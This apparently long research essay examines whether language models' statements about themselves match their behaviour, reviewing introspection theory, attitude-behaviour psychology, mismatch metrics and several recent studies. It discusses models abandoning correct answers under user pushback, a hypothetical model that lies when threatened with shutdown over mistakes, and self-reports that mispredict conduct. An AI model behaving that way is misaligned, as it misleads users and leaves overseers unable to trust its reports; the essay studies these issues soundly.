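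Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test for their condition. Some of the evidence would have to come from the model's internal organisation, for instance from experiments on activations, so a researcher with black-box access cannot establish that a model meets the condition.

The definition from Song and colleagues is more practical for such a researcher. It is about internal states, but the comparison behind it also applies to conduct. In the pushback example, an outsider could ask a different model to forecast the chemistry rate, which takes no more effort than asking the model itself. If the other model's forecast is just as good, the self-report contains nothing that required special access. Tests of self-prediction make this kind of comparison. Running the 20 chemistry questions would give a better answer than either forecast, but it takes more effort, so it does not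 count against the self-report.

A report that fails this comparison can still be true. The readers of the job application were right about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, even though strangers could have said the same. A developer who only wants to know whether a model gives in to users needs an accurate answer, wherever it comes from.

### Who is "I"?

In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova draws a different lesson from the temperature case. If I feel hungry, I may be wrong that the feeling is hunger, but I can hardly wonder whether I am the one feeling it. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. The model in the elephant test lacks it. Zakharova's question, "Someone has a high temperature setting, but is it me?", can arise there because the model judges text that any system could have written.

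It is difficult to say what a model's self-report claims because "I" could refer to several things. Take the sentence "I don't give in when I'm right." If "I" means the weights, the sentence has to hold under every system prompt, including one that tells the model to play a pushover, and hardly any claim about conduct would meet that standard. If "I" means the trained character, the Assistant, the sentence covers ordinary conversations, and a role-play is not a counterexample. If "I" means the speaker in this one conversation, giving in once, ten messages earlier, could refute the sentence, and what happened in other conversations would be irrelevant.

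*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that the network has no particular reason to treat "I" as referring to itself, because most of the first-person text in its training came from other authors. The essay compares the model's task to continuing a Reddit thread in which a stranger has begun a sentence with "When I try to examine my visual perception, I". Your own introspection wouldn't help you much in guessing the next words. Likewise, a model might be able to introspect but not do so when it writes the Assistant's lines.

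The same essay explains how self-reports could be accurate anyway. A model that writes dialogue for Spider-Man will have him praise justice in an interview and turn down a villain's offer to rule the town together. The network draws on one description of Spider-Man for both lines and does not need to examine itself to write either. If it has a similar description of the Assistant, that description could shape both what the Assistant says about itself and what it does. This account fits the distinction that Marks and colleagues make between the network and the character. It is also a reason to expect some agreement between reports and behaviour, but only for traits that the description covers, which may not include a habit of giving in to polite disagreement.

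Zakharova goes further and denies that there is anyone to do the introspecting. Following the philosopher Jonathan Birch, she notes that each step of a conversation is processed separately, possibly in a different data centre, and that little besides the text of the chat connects the steps. In her view, that text cannot make a lasting subject in the way that a person's memories, beliefs and intentions do. Comșa and Shanahan see a related difficulty in that someone could give one model's conversation to another model, which would continue as if it had written the earlier replies itself. They reduced the problem by asking for the elephant sentence and the report on it in a single response.

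If Zakharova is right, "introspection" is the wrong word for anything current models do, but researchers could still check the models' reports. A researcher can question a model in one configuration and then test it in the same configuration, taking "I" to mean whatever system produces replies under those settings. The settings must stay the same, but there need not be a lasting subject.

### "I value honesty" as a commitment

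A self-report can describe the speaker, accurately or not, but "I value honesty" may instead express a commitment. A person asked "Do you value honesty?" can look back at how honest they have been, or they can consider whether honesty is worth valuing and decide that it is. The second kind of answer is an avowal in Moran's sense. It commits the speaker to honesty without predicting how honest they will be.

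Moran uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. The gambler's decision commits him to staying away from the tables, but he also knows his own history and can see that his resolution is a psychological fact about him, one that may not be strong enough. If he is back at the tables a week later, he has broken his resolution. It would be odd to criticize him for a poor forecast, because he was not making one.

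When conduct doesn't match a statement about it, the statement is at fault if it was a forecast, and the conduct is at fault if it was a commitment, so the two cases need different remedies. Suppose a model says that it never abandons a correct answer but in fact abandons a quarter of them. Its developer could train it to say "about 25% of the time", which would make the forecast accurate but leave users with the same bad answers.

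Moran writes about people, and his account does not show that a model can commit itself to anything. He holds that a person's avowal has authority because the reasons behind it also govern the attitude. For a model, the counterpart would be that whatever leads it to endorse honesty also affects what it does. Researchers can investigate this by checking, for example, whether a model deceives users less often after endorsing honesty earlier in the conversation, or whether versions that endorse honesty more firmly deceive less. Lapses alone would not show that the model lacks a commitment, since people lapse too. But if the endorsement never affected its behaviour, there would be little reason to call it a commitment.

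People can use this reading as an excuse. Moran describes a form of bad faith in which a person switches tactically between the two standpoints, swapping the demands of one for those of the other. People who rely on a model's statements could do something similar. A company might quote "I value honesty" to reassure customers about how its product will behave, and then, when the product deceives someone in a test, explain that the sentence only expressed an ideal. Anyone who uses the sentence to reassure people about conduct is using it as a forecast and should accept having it tested as one.

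The wording of a question can make it clearer whether the question is theoretical or deliberative. Blandfort and Pawar ask for a number out of 100, which is a theoretical question, so it is fair to score Llama-3.3-70B's answer of 0% as a forecast. The model may still have reached that number deliberatively. If it in effect considered whether there is any good reason to drop a correct answer, it would find none and answer zero for chemistry, law and every other subject. The gambler who announces that he will play on none of the next hundred nights gets his number the same way. This would explain why the model's answer never varied, but so would a trained habit of giving reassuring answers, and we can't tell from the zeros alone which explanation is right.

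## What counts as a mismatch and how to calculate it

A researcher can calculate the difference between Llama-3.3-70B's answer of 0% and a measured rate without knowing what produced the answer. The difference means little if the question and the test concern different conduct, or if the rate comes from only a few trials. Social psychologists have argued since the 1930s about when a person's words and actions really conflict, and most of what we need to define a mismatch comes from their debate.

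### A letter to 250 hotels and restaurants

Between 1930 and 1932, the American sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time of open prejudice against Chinese people. *Attitudes and Behaviour*, a set of university lecture slides on the study, reports that they visited 67 hotels, auto-camps and tourist homes and 184 restaurants and cafés. Only one of these 251 places, an auto-camp, turned them away. In 72 of the restaurants and cafés, the staff treated them with more than ordinary consideration.

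Six months after each visit, LaPiere wrote to ask, "Will you accept members of the Chinese race as guests in your establishment?" He received 128 replies, with 118 noes, nine unsure and one yes. Another 128 replies came from places the couple had never visited, with 113 noes, 14 unsure and one yes. The answers were so similar that the visits can hardly have caused the refusals.

People often cite LaPiere's 1934 study as proof that attitudes do not guide behaviour. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, call this a common misinterpretation. LaPiere defined an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, so hotel staff showed their attitude by what they did at the desk. He found a gap between that tendency and what a questionnaire measures.

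The comparison also has two faults. Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, repeat an objection from 1973 that the person who served the couple may not have been the person who answered the letter, and a desk clerk's courtesy does not contradict an owner's reply. The letter also asked about "members of the Chinese race", while the staff met a charming, well-dressed couple who spoke unaccented English and were usually with LaPiere, a white American. Staff served the couple 31 times in his absence, so his presence cannot explain all the service they received. Researchers can repeat the first fault with a language model by questioning it under one system prompt and testing it under another, and the second by asking it about users in general and testing it with one unusual user.

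### Saying can be easier than doing

In 1963 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the hotels might not have been inconsistent. Refusing guests by letter is easier than refusing a polite couple at the desk. A strongly prejudiced owner would do both, and an unprejudiced owner would do neither. A moderately prejudiced owner would refuse by letter but give in at the desk. This is the pattern LaPiere found, and Campbell called it pseudo-inconsistency.

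Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, compare the idea to a maths test. A pupil who gets the addition right and the integration wrong isn't inconsistent, but it would be puzzling if a pupil could integrate and couldn't add. By the same reasoning, it would be puzzling if a hotel turned the couple away and then wrote that it welcomed Chinese guests.

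Now take a model that professes honesty, tells the truth in ordinary conversations, and lies only when the system prompt threatens to shut it down over any admitted mistake. Professing honesty is easy, and admitting a mistake under that threat is hard. One disposition of moderate strength could produce both. Kaiser and Wilson express this with the Rasch model, which gives the probability that somebody performs an act:

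P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

Here θ is the strength of the disposition and δ is the difficulty of the act. Suppose θ is 1 for this model's honesty, and δ is −3 for professing honesty and 2 for telling the truth under threat. The model would then profess honesty 98% of the time and tell the truth under threat 27% of the time, with the same θ in both cases.

By Campbell's argument, a model can lie when honesty is difficult without contradicting the general statement "I value honesty". But if the model forecasts that it would tell the truth under that same threat and then lies in 73% of trials, the forecast is wrong, even if the difficulty of telling the truth explains the lies. The lies also contradict the statement "I never lie", because "never" includes difficult situations.

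The evidence from people for Campbell's account is mixed. In one experiment that Ajzen and colleagues describe, participants decided whether to give money to a scholarship fund, once hypothetically and once with real payment. Campbell's account implies that those who agreed only hypothetically should have had weaker attitudes towards giving than those who agreed both times, but their attitudes were no less favourable. However, researchers who ordered 50 environmental behaviours by difficulty could predict fairly well which of them a person would perform. Ajzen and colleagues conclude that "the jury is still out".

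The Rasch model requires roughly the same order of difficulty for everyone. Huang and Zhang's pushback results make that doubtful for language models, because different language models gave in to different kinds of objection. A researcher could also defend any professed value by calling every situation in which the model lapsed "difficult". To avoid this circular reasoning, Kaiser and Wilson separate the behaviours they use to estimate an attitude from the behaviours they want to explain. A researcher who uses difficulty to explain a model's lapses should likewise establish the order of difficulty beforehand, on other trials.

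### The question and the act have to match

Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) gave a more practical rule in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*. They described any act by its action, target, context and time, and found that attitudes and behaviour correlated strongly only when the two measurements matched in at least target and action. In later versions of the rule, all four elements should match.

*Attitudes and Behaviour* summarises a study in which Davidson and Jaccard used married women's attitudes to predict whether they would use oral contraceptives over the following two years. Use correlated at 0.08 with the women's attitude towards birth control, 0.32 with their attitude towards oral contraceptives, 0.53 with their attitude towards using oral contraceptives, and 0.57 with their attitude towards using them during the next two years. Most of the increase in correlation came from naming the right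 target and action.

In the studies that Ajzen and Fishbein reviewed, how closely the questions matched the behaviour correlated at 0.83 with how strongly attitude and behaviour were related. But studies with well-matched questions may have been better in other ways too, which makes this figure less convincing. A later analysis by Kraus avoids this problem by combining eight studies that varied the match and held everything else constant. Attitudes towards the specific behaviour correlated with it at 0.54, and general attitudes at 0.13.

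General attitudes predict general patterns of behaviour better than they predict single acts. In a study of religiosity, attitudes towards religion predicted most single acts poorly but correlated at 0.61 to 0.71 with an index of 100 religious behaviours. Participants reported their own behaviour, so the index is weaker evidence than a record of conduct would be. Still, the result supports testing a general statement such as "I value honesty" across many kinds of situation.

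In the pushback example, the action is abandoning a correct answer, the target is a user who insists on a particular wrong option, and the context is a multiple-choice chemistry question in a new conversation. The question "Do you stand by your answers?" specifies almost none of this. Time matters differently for models than for people. In research on condom use, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 after one month but only 0.12 after a year, partly because people change their minds. A fixed set of weights does not change in this way, but a company can replace the model in a product without changing the product's name. For a model, the time element therefore means the version and the point in the conversation at which the user objects.

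A mismatch is a difference between self-report and behaviour that is larger than measurement noise, where both concern the same conduct in the same configuration. The difference LaPiere found at hotels would not qualify, because the letter was about a broader group than the couple and may have been answered by a different person than the one who received them.

Noise is often larger than people expect. In the invented chemistry example, the 25% rate came from four lapses in 16, and its 95% interval runs from about 10% to 50%, so a model that had reported 15% would not have shown a mismatch. A report of 0% does show one, because even if the true rate were 0.5%, a test would produce four or more lapses in 16 only about once in a million attempts.

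### Four formulas and a worked example

Let s be the rate a model reports in a condition, b the rate a researcher measures there, and n the number of conditions. Σ means "add up over all conditions", and a bar over a symbol means its average.

- Mean signed error = Σ(s − b) / n. A negative result means that the model understates the behaviour on average.
- Mean absolute error = Σ|s − b| / n. This ignores the direction of each error, so overstatements and understatements cannot cancel out.
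- Correlation across conditions = Σ(s − s̄)(b − b̄) / √[Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(b − b̄)²].
- Rank correlation of values = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]. Here n is the number of values, and d is the difference between a value's rank in what the model says and its rank in what it chooses. The formula assumes no ties.

Suppose a model abandons correct answers at rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in four subjects. Three possible sets of reports score as follows, with errors in percentage points.

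| Reported rates (%) | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, 30 | −10 | 10 | +1 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 0 | 20 | −1 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 | 10 | undefined |

The reports of 0, 10, 20 and 30 make the first model look better than it is, but they rank the subjects correctly. A developer with time to fix only one subject could use them to pick the worst. The model that answers 25 every time would not help with that choice, but it would give a customer the right overall rate if all four subjects came up equally often. Mean absolute error alone does not show this difference, because it is the same for both models.

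Reports of 40, 30, 20 and 10 have an average signed error of zero but would lead the developer to start with the best subject. They contain as much information as the perfectly ordered set, because subtracting each from 50 gives the true rate. Nobody could know to make that correction, or to add 10 to the understated reports, without having measured the behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B's zeros would have a signed error of −25 and an absolute error of 25 against these rates.

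Rank correlation suits claims about priorities, which aren't naturally expressed as percentages. If a model says it ranks honesty, kindness, privacy and creativity in that order, but its choices put kindness ahead of honesty, those two values are each one place off, so Σd² is 2 and the rank correlation is 0.8. The measure is nearly useless for very short lists. With three values, the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and a random order scores at least 0.5 half the time. Nottingham criticises rankings of only two or three items for this reason in a blog post on earlier studies of models' stated and revealed preferences. With 16 values, a random order scores above 0.5 or below −0.5 only about one time in 20.

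### How noise lowers a correlation

Random error in either measurement pulls a correlation towards zero, even if the model describes itself perfectly. The true rates of the four subjects above have a variance of 125 squared percentage points. With 20 usable trials per subject, chance adds an average of 87.5 to the variance of the measured rates. Reliability is the share of the total variance that comes from the true rates, here 125 / 212.5, or 0.59. If a model reported every true rate exactly, the expected correlation between its reports and the measured rates across many subjects with a similar spread would be only √0.59, or 0.77. With 200 trials per subject, the reliability rises to 0.93 and the expected correlation to 0.97.

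This limit is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements. When the reports are noisy as well, the ceiling is the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together. The psychologist Charles Spearman showed in 1904 how to correct for it:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of reports × reliability of behaviour)

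The formula works because independent errors increase the variance of each measurement but not the covariance between them. If the reports have a reliability of 0.9 and the behavioural rates have a reliability of 0.5, the ceiling is √0.45, or about 0.67. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.30 by this ceiling gives about 0.45. Reporting only the 0.30 would make the model's self-description look less accurate than it is, because the behavioural test's unreliability accounts for part of the low correlation.

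Spearman's correction is unreliable when the errors in the two measurements are not independent. Suppose a researcher uses the same oddly worded chemistry questions for both the self-report and the behavioural test, and the odd wording pushes both numbers up. The observed correlation is then already too high, and dividing it by 0.67 makes it higher still.

Correcting for unreliability also cannot fix a question that measures the wrong thing. Contreras's questionnaire was highly reliable, but its correlation with human ratings was only 0.09. Even if those ratings had a reliability of just 0.5, the correction would raise the correlation only to 0.13, so random noise was not the main reason the correlation was weak.

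When reliabilities are very low, the correction can give impossible results. With reliabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, it raises an observed correlation of 0.30 to 1.22, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. The reliabilities are also estimates, and small errors in them change the result most when they are low. The correction increases the margin of error along with the correlation, so it never makes an inconclusive study conclusive.

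The corrected 0.45 estimates how closely the underlying reported and actual rates are related. The uncorrected 0.30 is the right number for judging how well one noisy report predicts one noisy test.

### Is 77.5% more than 65.6%?

In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (December 2025), Andric tested 24 models from nine providers and reported that they claimed to be 77.5% altruistic but acted altruistically 65.6% of the time. He calls the difference between the two figures the "Calibration Gap" and proposes it as a standard measure of alignment. It is a signed error, calculated by subtracting the behavioural score from the self-reported score. The gap here is 11.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 7.1 to 16.7, and Andric attributes overconfidence to 18 of the 24 models.

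The 65.6% is the rate at which models chose to favour others over the person deciding. Each model went through 17 short dilemmas three times and had to choose between two options, such as keeping $100 or donating all of it. The 77.5% is a rescaled average rather than a rate. The models rated their agreement with 15 statements from 1 to 7, and Andric rescaled their average of 5.65 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 6.

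One of the statements reads, in part, "I generally lean toward options that help others more". A model that picks the altruistic option 65.6% of the time does generally lean that way, so it could accurately answer 6 or 7, which the rescaling turns into 83% or 100%. If it answered every statement like this, it would show a gap of 18 to 34 points without having said anything false. A model that behaves the same way but rates itself more cautiously might answer 5 throughout, for a score of 67% and almost no gap. The difference between the two gaps would come from how the models use the rating scale.

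The conduct described in the statements and the dilemmas also doesn't match well. Andric lists as a limitation that models had to advise a friend in the dilemmas, so they were recommending altruism, not practising it. Many of the 15 statements are also about advice to users, so the two sides match better in this respect than his caution suggests. They differ more in how much the helper must sacrifice or risk. One statement is about encouraging a small favour that is little trouble for the user, while one dilemma is about whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help. Campbell would expect less altruism in the harder case, and waiting may be better advice there.

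The available answers also affected the rate. In a pilot study with a third option, "Balanced", all the models chose it every time, so their rate of purely altruistic choices was zero. It would be absurd to conclude from this that the models' claims were 77.5 points too high.

The study's correlation avoids the problem with units, since rescaling either measure evenly leaves a correlation unchanged. Models that claimed more altruism tended to choose it more often, with a correlation of 0.36 and a 95% interval of −0.04 to 0.66. If the two measures had reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, correcting for unreliability would give 0.54, with an interval of −0.06 to 0.98. The data are therefore consistent with self-report being either useless or a very good predictor of behaviour, and they do not support Andric's conclusion that what models say about their values does not predict what they will do. He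 is more careful in his results, where he notes that the sample was too small to detect moderate correlations.

His cut-off for individual models is also too fine, since he calls a model well calibrated if the gap is at most five points. Even if a model's 51 answers were independent, a rate near 66% would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The answers are three repeats of 17 dilemmas, so they provide less information about how the model would handle new dilemmas than 51 independent answers would.

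The 11.9 points do not yet measure a mismatch, though the models may still have described themselves inaccurately. One of Andric's recommendations would fix this: asking models to predict their behaviour. Researchers could ask a model in how many of 100 such dilemmas it would advise the altruistic option, as Blandfort and Pawar asked about pushback. The self-report and the measured behaviour would then both be rates.

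### When "it depends" is an allowed answer

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) directly examined the effect of the available answers. It ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, in two ways for each of 24 models. For the stated ranking, each model chose which of two values should take priority, for every pair, in both orders and in five wordings. The revealed ranking came from each model's choices between two actions in 3,000 written dilemmas, so it is behavioural evidence about answers to such dilemmas. A chosen action counted as a win for the values that supported it, and a rating system borrowed from chess turned the wins and losses into ranks.

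In the basic version, the model had to choose one of two options every time. In the expanded version, it could also answer that the options were equal or that it depended. Mahajan and colleagues left these neutral answers out of the rankings and reported how common they were.

When the researchers allowed neutral answers only in the stated questions, the rank correlation between stated and revealed values rose markedly across models. For Llama 3.1 405B it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. A correlation of 0.2 could easily arise from a random order. When they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models. The weights stayed the same and the temperature was zero, so sampling played almost no part.

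They explain the rise by arguing that a forced choice records a faint preference as if it were a firm one. Removing the faint preferences leaves priorities that are more likely to show up in the dilemmas. That is plausible, but the improved score covers only the comparisons on which the model stated a preference. The share of neutral answers to the stated questions ranged from 48.2% to 100%. Each model answered 1,200 of these questions about 120 pairs of values, so a model that was neutral 90% of the time would leave an average of one non-neutral answer per pair. A correlation of 0.7 means less for that model than for one that was rarely neutral, so a researcher should report the share of neutral answers beside the correlation.

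The fall towards zero is even easier to misread. A model that answers "it depends" about privacy and truthfulness in general, and again when a dilemma sets them against each other, is consistent. The rank correlation ignores all such agreement and uses only the few decisive answers that remain. Mahajan and colleagues call it an unreliable summary in these circumstances. The revealed ranking has become so unreliable, and the noise ceiling therefore so low, that we can infer little about any mismatch from a low correlation.

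The answer options also affected whether consistency appeared to improve with capability. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, more capable models tended to show closer agreement between stated and revealed values when only the stated questions allowed neutral answers (a rank correlation of 0.58). When the questions for both stated and revealed values forced a choice, the correlation was −0.2, which is compatible with chance.

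Mahajan and colleagues also tried to reduce the mismatch by putting each model's stated ranking into its system prompt before the dilemmas and instructing the model to follow it strictly. A few models then followed their ranking somewhat more closely, many followed it less closely, and the Claude models consistently got worse. Because this changed only the behavioural test, it measures how well models follow a written list of priorities. It doesn't show whether the original rankings were accurate.

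"It depends" is often the most accurate answer to a question about privacy in general, because the question leaves out the facts that would decide it. A dilemma supplies those facts, and declining to choose can have consequences. For example, a model assigned to monitor a clinical trial lets the trial continue if it declines to choose. Whether a test should permit abstention depends on whether the model could abstain in the use the researcher cares about.

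The pushback test needs a similar decision about how to score hedges. Suppose that, of 16 correct chemistry answers, the model keeps eight, abandons four and hedges on four by saying that both options have merit. Its rate of giving in is 25% if a hedge counts as holding firm, 33% if the researcher drops the hedges, and 50% if a hedge counts as giving in. A self-report of 30% would be too high, about right or much too low, depending on the rule. The researcher has to choose the rule before seeing the results and state it in the question to the model.

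## When reports and behaviour agree and when they do not

Researchers who want a self-report from a language model often give it a personality questionnaire written for people. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether the answers predict behaviour. They used the Big Five Inventory, which scores openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the capacity to control oneself and pursue goals.

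The answers did look like a personality. Post-training made them about 40% less variable on the Big Five and 45% less variable on self-regulation. The traits also correlated much as they do in people, with more conscientious and less neurotic answers accompanying higher self-regulation.

Han and colleagues then gave 12 post-trained models tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, the model is told that good cards add points and bad cards subtract them, then decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Other tasks measured social bias, the accuracy of a model's stated confidence, and whether it changes its answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagrees. The researchers used studies of people to predict the direction in which each trait should affect each behaviour. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the predicted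 direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

This shows that the models' answers do not relate to their behaviour as people's do, but not that the two are unrelated. Chance would make about 5% of links significant at the usual threshold, so 24% suggests some relation. However, nobody could use that relation without first measuring the behaviour to learn its direction. The researchers also looked for links within each model, across runs that differed in temperature, system prompt and random seed. The less a model's self-description varies between runs, the harder it is to detect a link with its behaviour, so an accurate profile could fail this test because it is stable.

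Some of the larger models did better. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B matched the human direction in 82% of cases, which is above chance. The results for GPT-4o (68%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64%) could still be due to chance.

### Are human questionnaires the wrong tool?

A questionnaire about human personality may not cover the ways in which language models differ from one another. The models tested in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) could also usually tell which value or trait an item measured. A model that recognises "has a forgiving nature" as an item about agreeableness can answer all such items alike, even if it has no tendency to be agreeable.

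They rewrote the items to make this harder. For example, "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going when others have nothing left to say. Across eight open-weight models, the five traits then explained 24% of the variation in answers, down from 49%. On a questionnaire about values, the drop was smaller, from 53% to 43%, and could be due to chance.

Song, Choi and colleagues also compared the questionnaire profiles with the probabilities that each model assigned to prepared answers to real users' questions. Human raters had linked these answers to particular values and traits. Two questionnaires about the same values ranked them similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.74, but their correlation with the answer probabilities was only about 0.3. For the Big Five, the figures were 0.77 between questionnaires and at most 0.26 with the probabilities. These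 probabilities aren't quite behaviour, because the models did not write the answers. But people's questionnaire scores did predict which of the answers they identified with, so the answers can show a connection with questionnaire scores.

Contreras wrote 300 items about things that language models do, rather than using human vocabulary. Examples include refusing harmless requests, adding unrequested disclaimers, and agreeing with a mistaken user. Of these items, 240 were statements to rate on a five-point scale, and 60 were scenarios with four options. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. The ratings fell into five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. For the final questionnaire, Contreras kept the 100 statements that best fitted these groups.

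To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that invite the behaviours without requiring them, and collected 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies, which gave each model a median of 37 ratings. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the full set, except that none rated replies from its own developer's models.

Human and machine raters broadly agreed about how the models behave, with a mean correlation of 0.51 across the five scales. The models' self-reports had a correlation of 0.09 with the human ratings (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18), far below the noise ceiling, which ranges from 0.55 to 0.78 depending on the scale.

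The result for guardedness is especially informative because people's ratings were most reliable on that scale. Models' self-reports correlated with those ratings at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it nearly two standard deviations above average.

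These correlations compare models with one another. The statement "I tend to be cautious" doesn't include a point of comparison, so each model could be using the scale in its own way. The result means a customer can't use the questionnaire to find the most cautious of 25 models. The correlations don't show whether a single model can report the situations in which it is more or less cautious.

The format of the questions mattered too. Models' rankings on rating items were unrelated to their rankings on scenario items about the same tendencies, with a mean correlation of −0.07. Behavioural results can also vary with the type of test. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences both from one-off decisions designed to reveal those preferences and from play in strategic games. The one-off decisions suggested more concern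 for a partner's payoff and for the environment than the games did.

### Verbosity, and models as judges

Verbosity was a partial exception in Contreras's study. Self-reports correlated with human ratings at 0.40, or 0.71 after correction for unreliability. But with only 25 models, the interval around 0.40 runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50 models. The verbosity scale also depends heavily on OpenAI's four models. Without them, its items no longer group together in the same way.

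Self-reported verbosity barely correlated with word count, but it correlated at 0.35 with how often the model offered further help. The scale therefore seems to measure unrequested extras more than length.

The responsiveness scale covers much of what people expect of a good assistant, such as adapting to the user and giving structured, engaged replies. On this scale, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with machine ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. A researcher who used only machine raters would have concluded that the models described themselves fairly well. Self-reports and machine ratings still agreed after adjusting for length, formatting and exclamation marks. One possible reason for this agreement is that the machine raters and the models they rate learned the same picture of a good assistant from similar training.

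The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 only just reaches significance (p = 0.04), in a single test that wasn't corrected for the study's many comparisons. It is a reason to check machine raters against people, but it doesn't establish that machine raters share a bias with self-reports. The evidence is clearer that machine raters can measure something different from what people perceive. Their verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

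### Asking about the specific act

Broad traits predict particular acts poorly even in people, so Han and colleagues might have got a different result with better-matched questions. Kocielnik and colleagues (2026), who include several of the same researchers, tested this in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They gave 11 models four tasks: the card game, yielding to a user over a moral dilemma, stating confidence honestly, and a test of implicit bias. They compared the Big Five with questions based on Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, which predicts a particular act from a person's attitude to it, the social pressure they perceive, their sense of control and their intention. For the card game, they asked whether the model intends to flip cards carefully, as well as the broader Big Five question of whether it sees itself as someone who is cautious.

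In the first experiment, each model answered the questions and then did the task in the same conversation. The researchers did not tell the model in the prompts that a task would follow or that it should act consistently with its answers. They repeated this about 54 times per model under varying settings and correlated the answers with the behaviour across those runs.

The specific questions predicted behaviour on three tasks, with average correlations of 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for yielding and 0.22 for the card game. No Big Five trait had an average correlation above 0.07 on any of them. For people, Kocielnik and colleagues cite correlations of about 0.47 between intention and behaviour, and rarely more than 0.20 between traits and behaviour. The models' average of 0.40 on these three tasks is close to the human figure for intentions, but individual models differed widely. Over all four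 tasks, Claude 4.5 Haiku averaged 0.75 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged −0.53.

On implicit bias, the correlation was −0.59. The more firmly a model said it intended to sort words without bias, the more stereotyped its sorting was. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as the expected result, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. But they put the usual human correlation on such tests at 0.15 to 0.25, and anyone who believed the model's statement would have been misled.

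Reports and behaviour can also disagree when the question matches the behaviour. Taubenfeld and colleagues, most of them at Google, rewrote questionnaire statements as claims about the advice a model gives and built scenarios from each claim. All 25 models placed themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. But the comparison used only scenarios that divided human raters, and the models had to pick a side, so a model that usually urges caution might still favour quick action in most of these cases. The rankings are better evidence of a mismatch, because the models that rated themselves higher on a trait were often not the ones whose advice showed more of it.

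### One conversation or two

Kocielnik and colleagues next put the questions and the task in separate conversations with the same settings. The effect differed sharply between tasks. The last column below gives the correlation between a model's behaviour with and without the questions in its context window.

| Task | Report and behaviour, same conversation | Report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour with and without the questions |
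|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Yielding to a user | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The agreement disappeared for yielding. The models still gave fairly similar answers about themselves in the two set-ups (0.59), so a change in the self-reports is unlikely to be the main reason. But their behaviour was completely different without the questions.

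Kocielnik and colleagues explain this as priming, in which an earlier cue influences a later response without any explicit instruction. Different versions of the questions described contrasting policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains in the card game. A model that has just assessed a policy tends to adopt it, so the questions act as a weak instruction. Self-report and behaviour then agree because both follow the wording of the questionnaire. In the pushback example, a developer might ask a model whether it will stand by its correct answers, test it in the same conversation, and see it do so. The developer would still learn little about how the model treats users who never ask that question.

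Stating an intention affects what a model does next, as we might hope if a self-report can be a commitment. But the wording of the questions had supplied much of that intention, and the effect on yielding did not extend to a new conversation.

Priming also makes the comparison with people less favourable to the models. The contraception studies measured behaviour long after asking the questions, so measuring a model's reports and behaviour in separate conversations is closer to what they did, and to how people ordinarily use a model. Only two of the 11 models still showed a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations, Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66). The correlation for Qwen 235B, the best model in Han and colleagues' study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

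The honesty result is the best evidence in this experiment that a self-report can be informative about the model's behaviour in a different conversation. However, the behavioural score for honesty depends on how confident the model says it is in its factual answers, so both measures rely partly on what the model says about itself. Kocielnik and colleagues call the finding provisional because the two versions of the honesty questions were not direct opposites, which ruled out one of their checks.

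### Personas change reports more than conduct

Companies often give a model a persona through the system prompt. So far, this has mainly changed the model's self-reports, though it might be expected to change behaviour too. When Han and colleagues prompted models to be agreeable, the models' self-rated agreeableness rose sharply, but their tendency to yield to users did not measurably change.

Kocielnik and colleagues tried 30 character descriptions, which made self-reports more consistent between conversations in three-quarters of the model-task combinations. Nine models had lacked a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations, and none of them gained one. The correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

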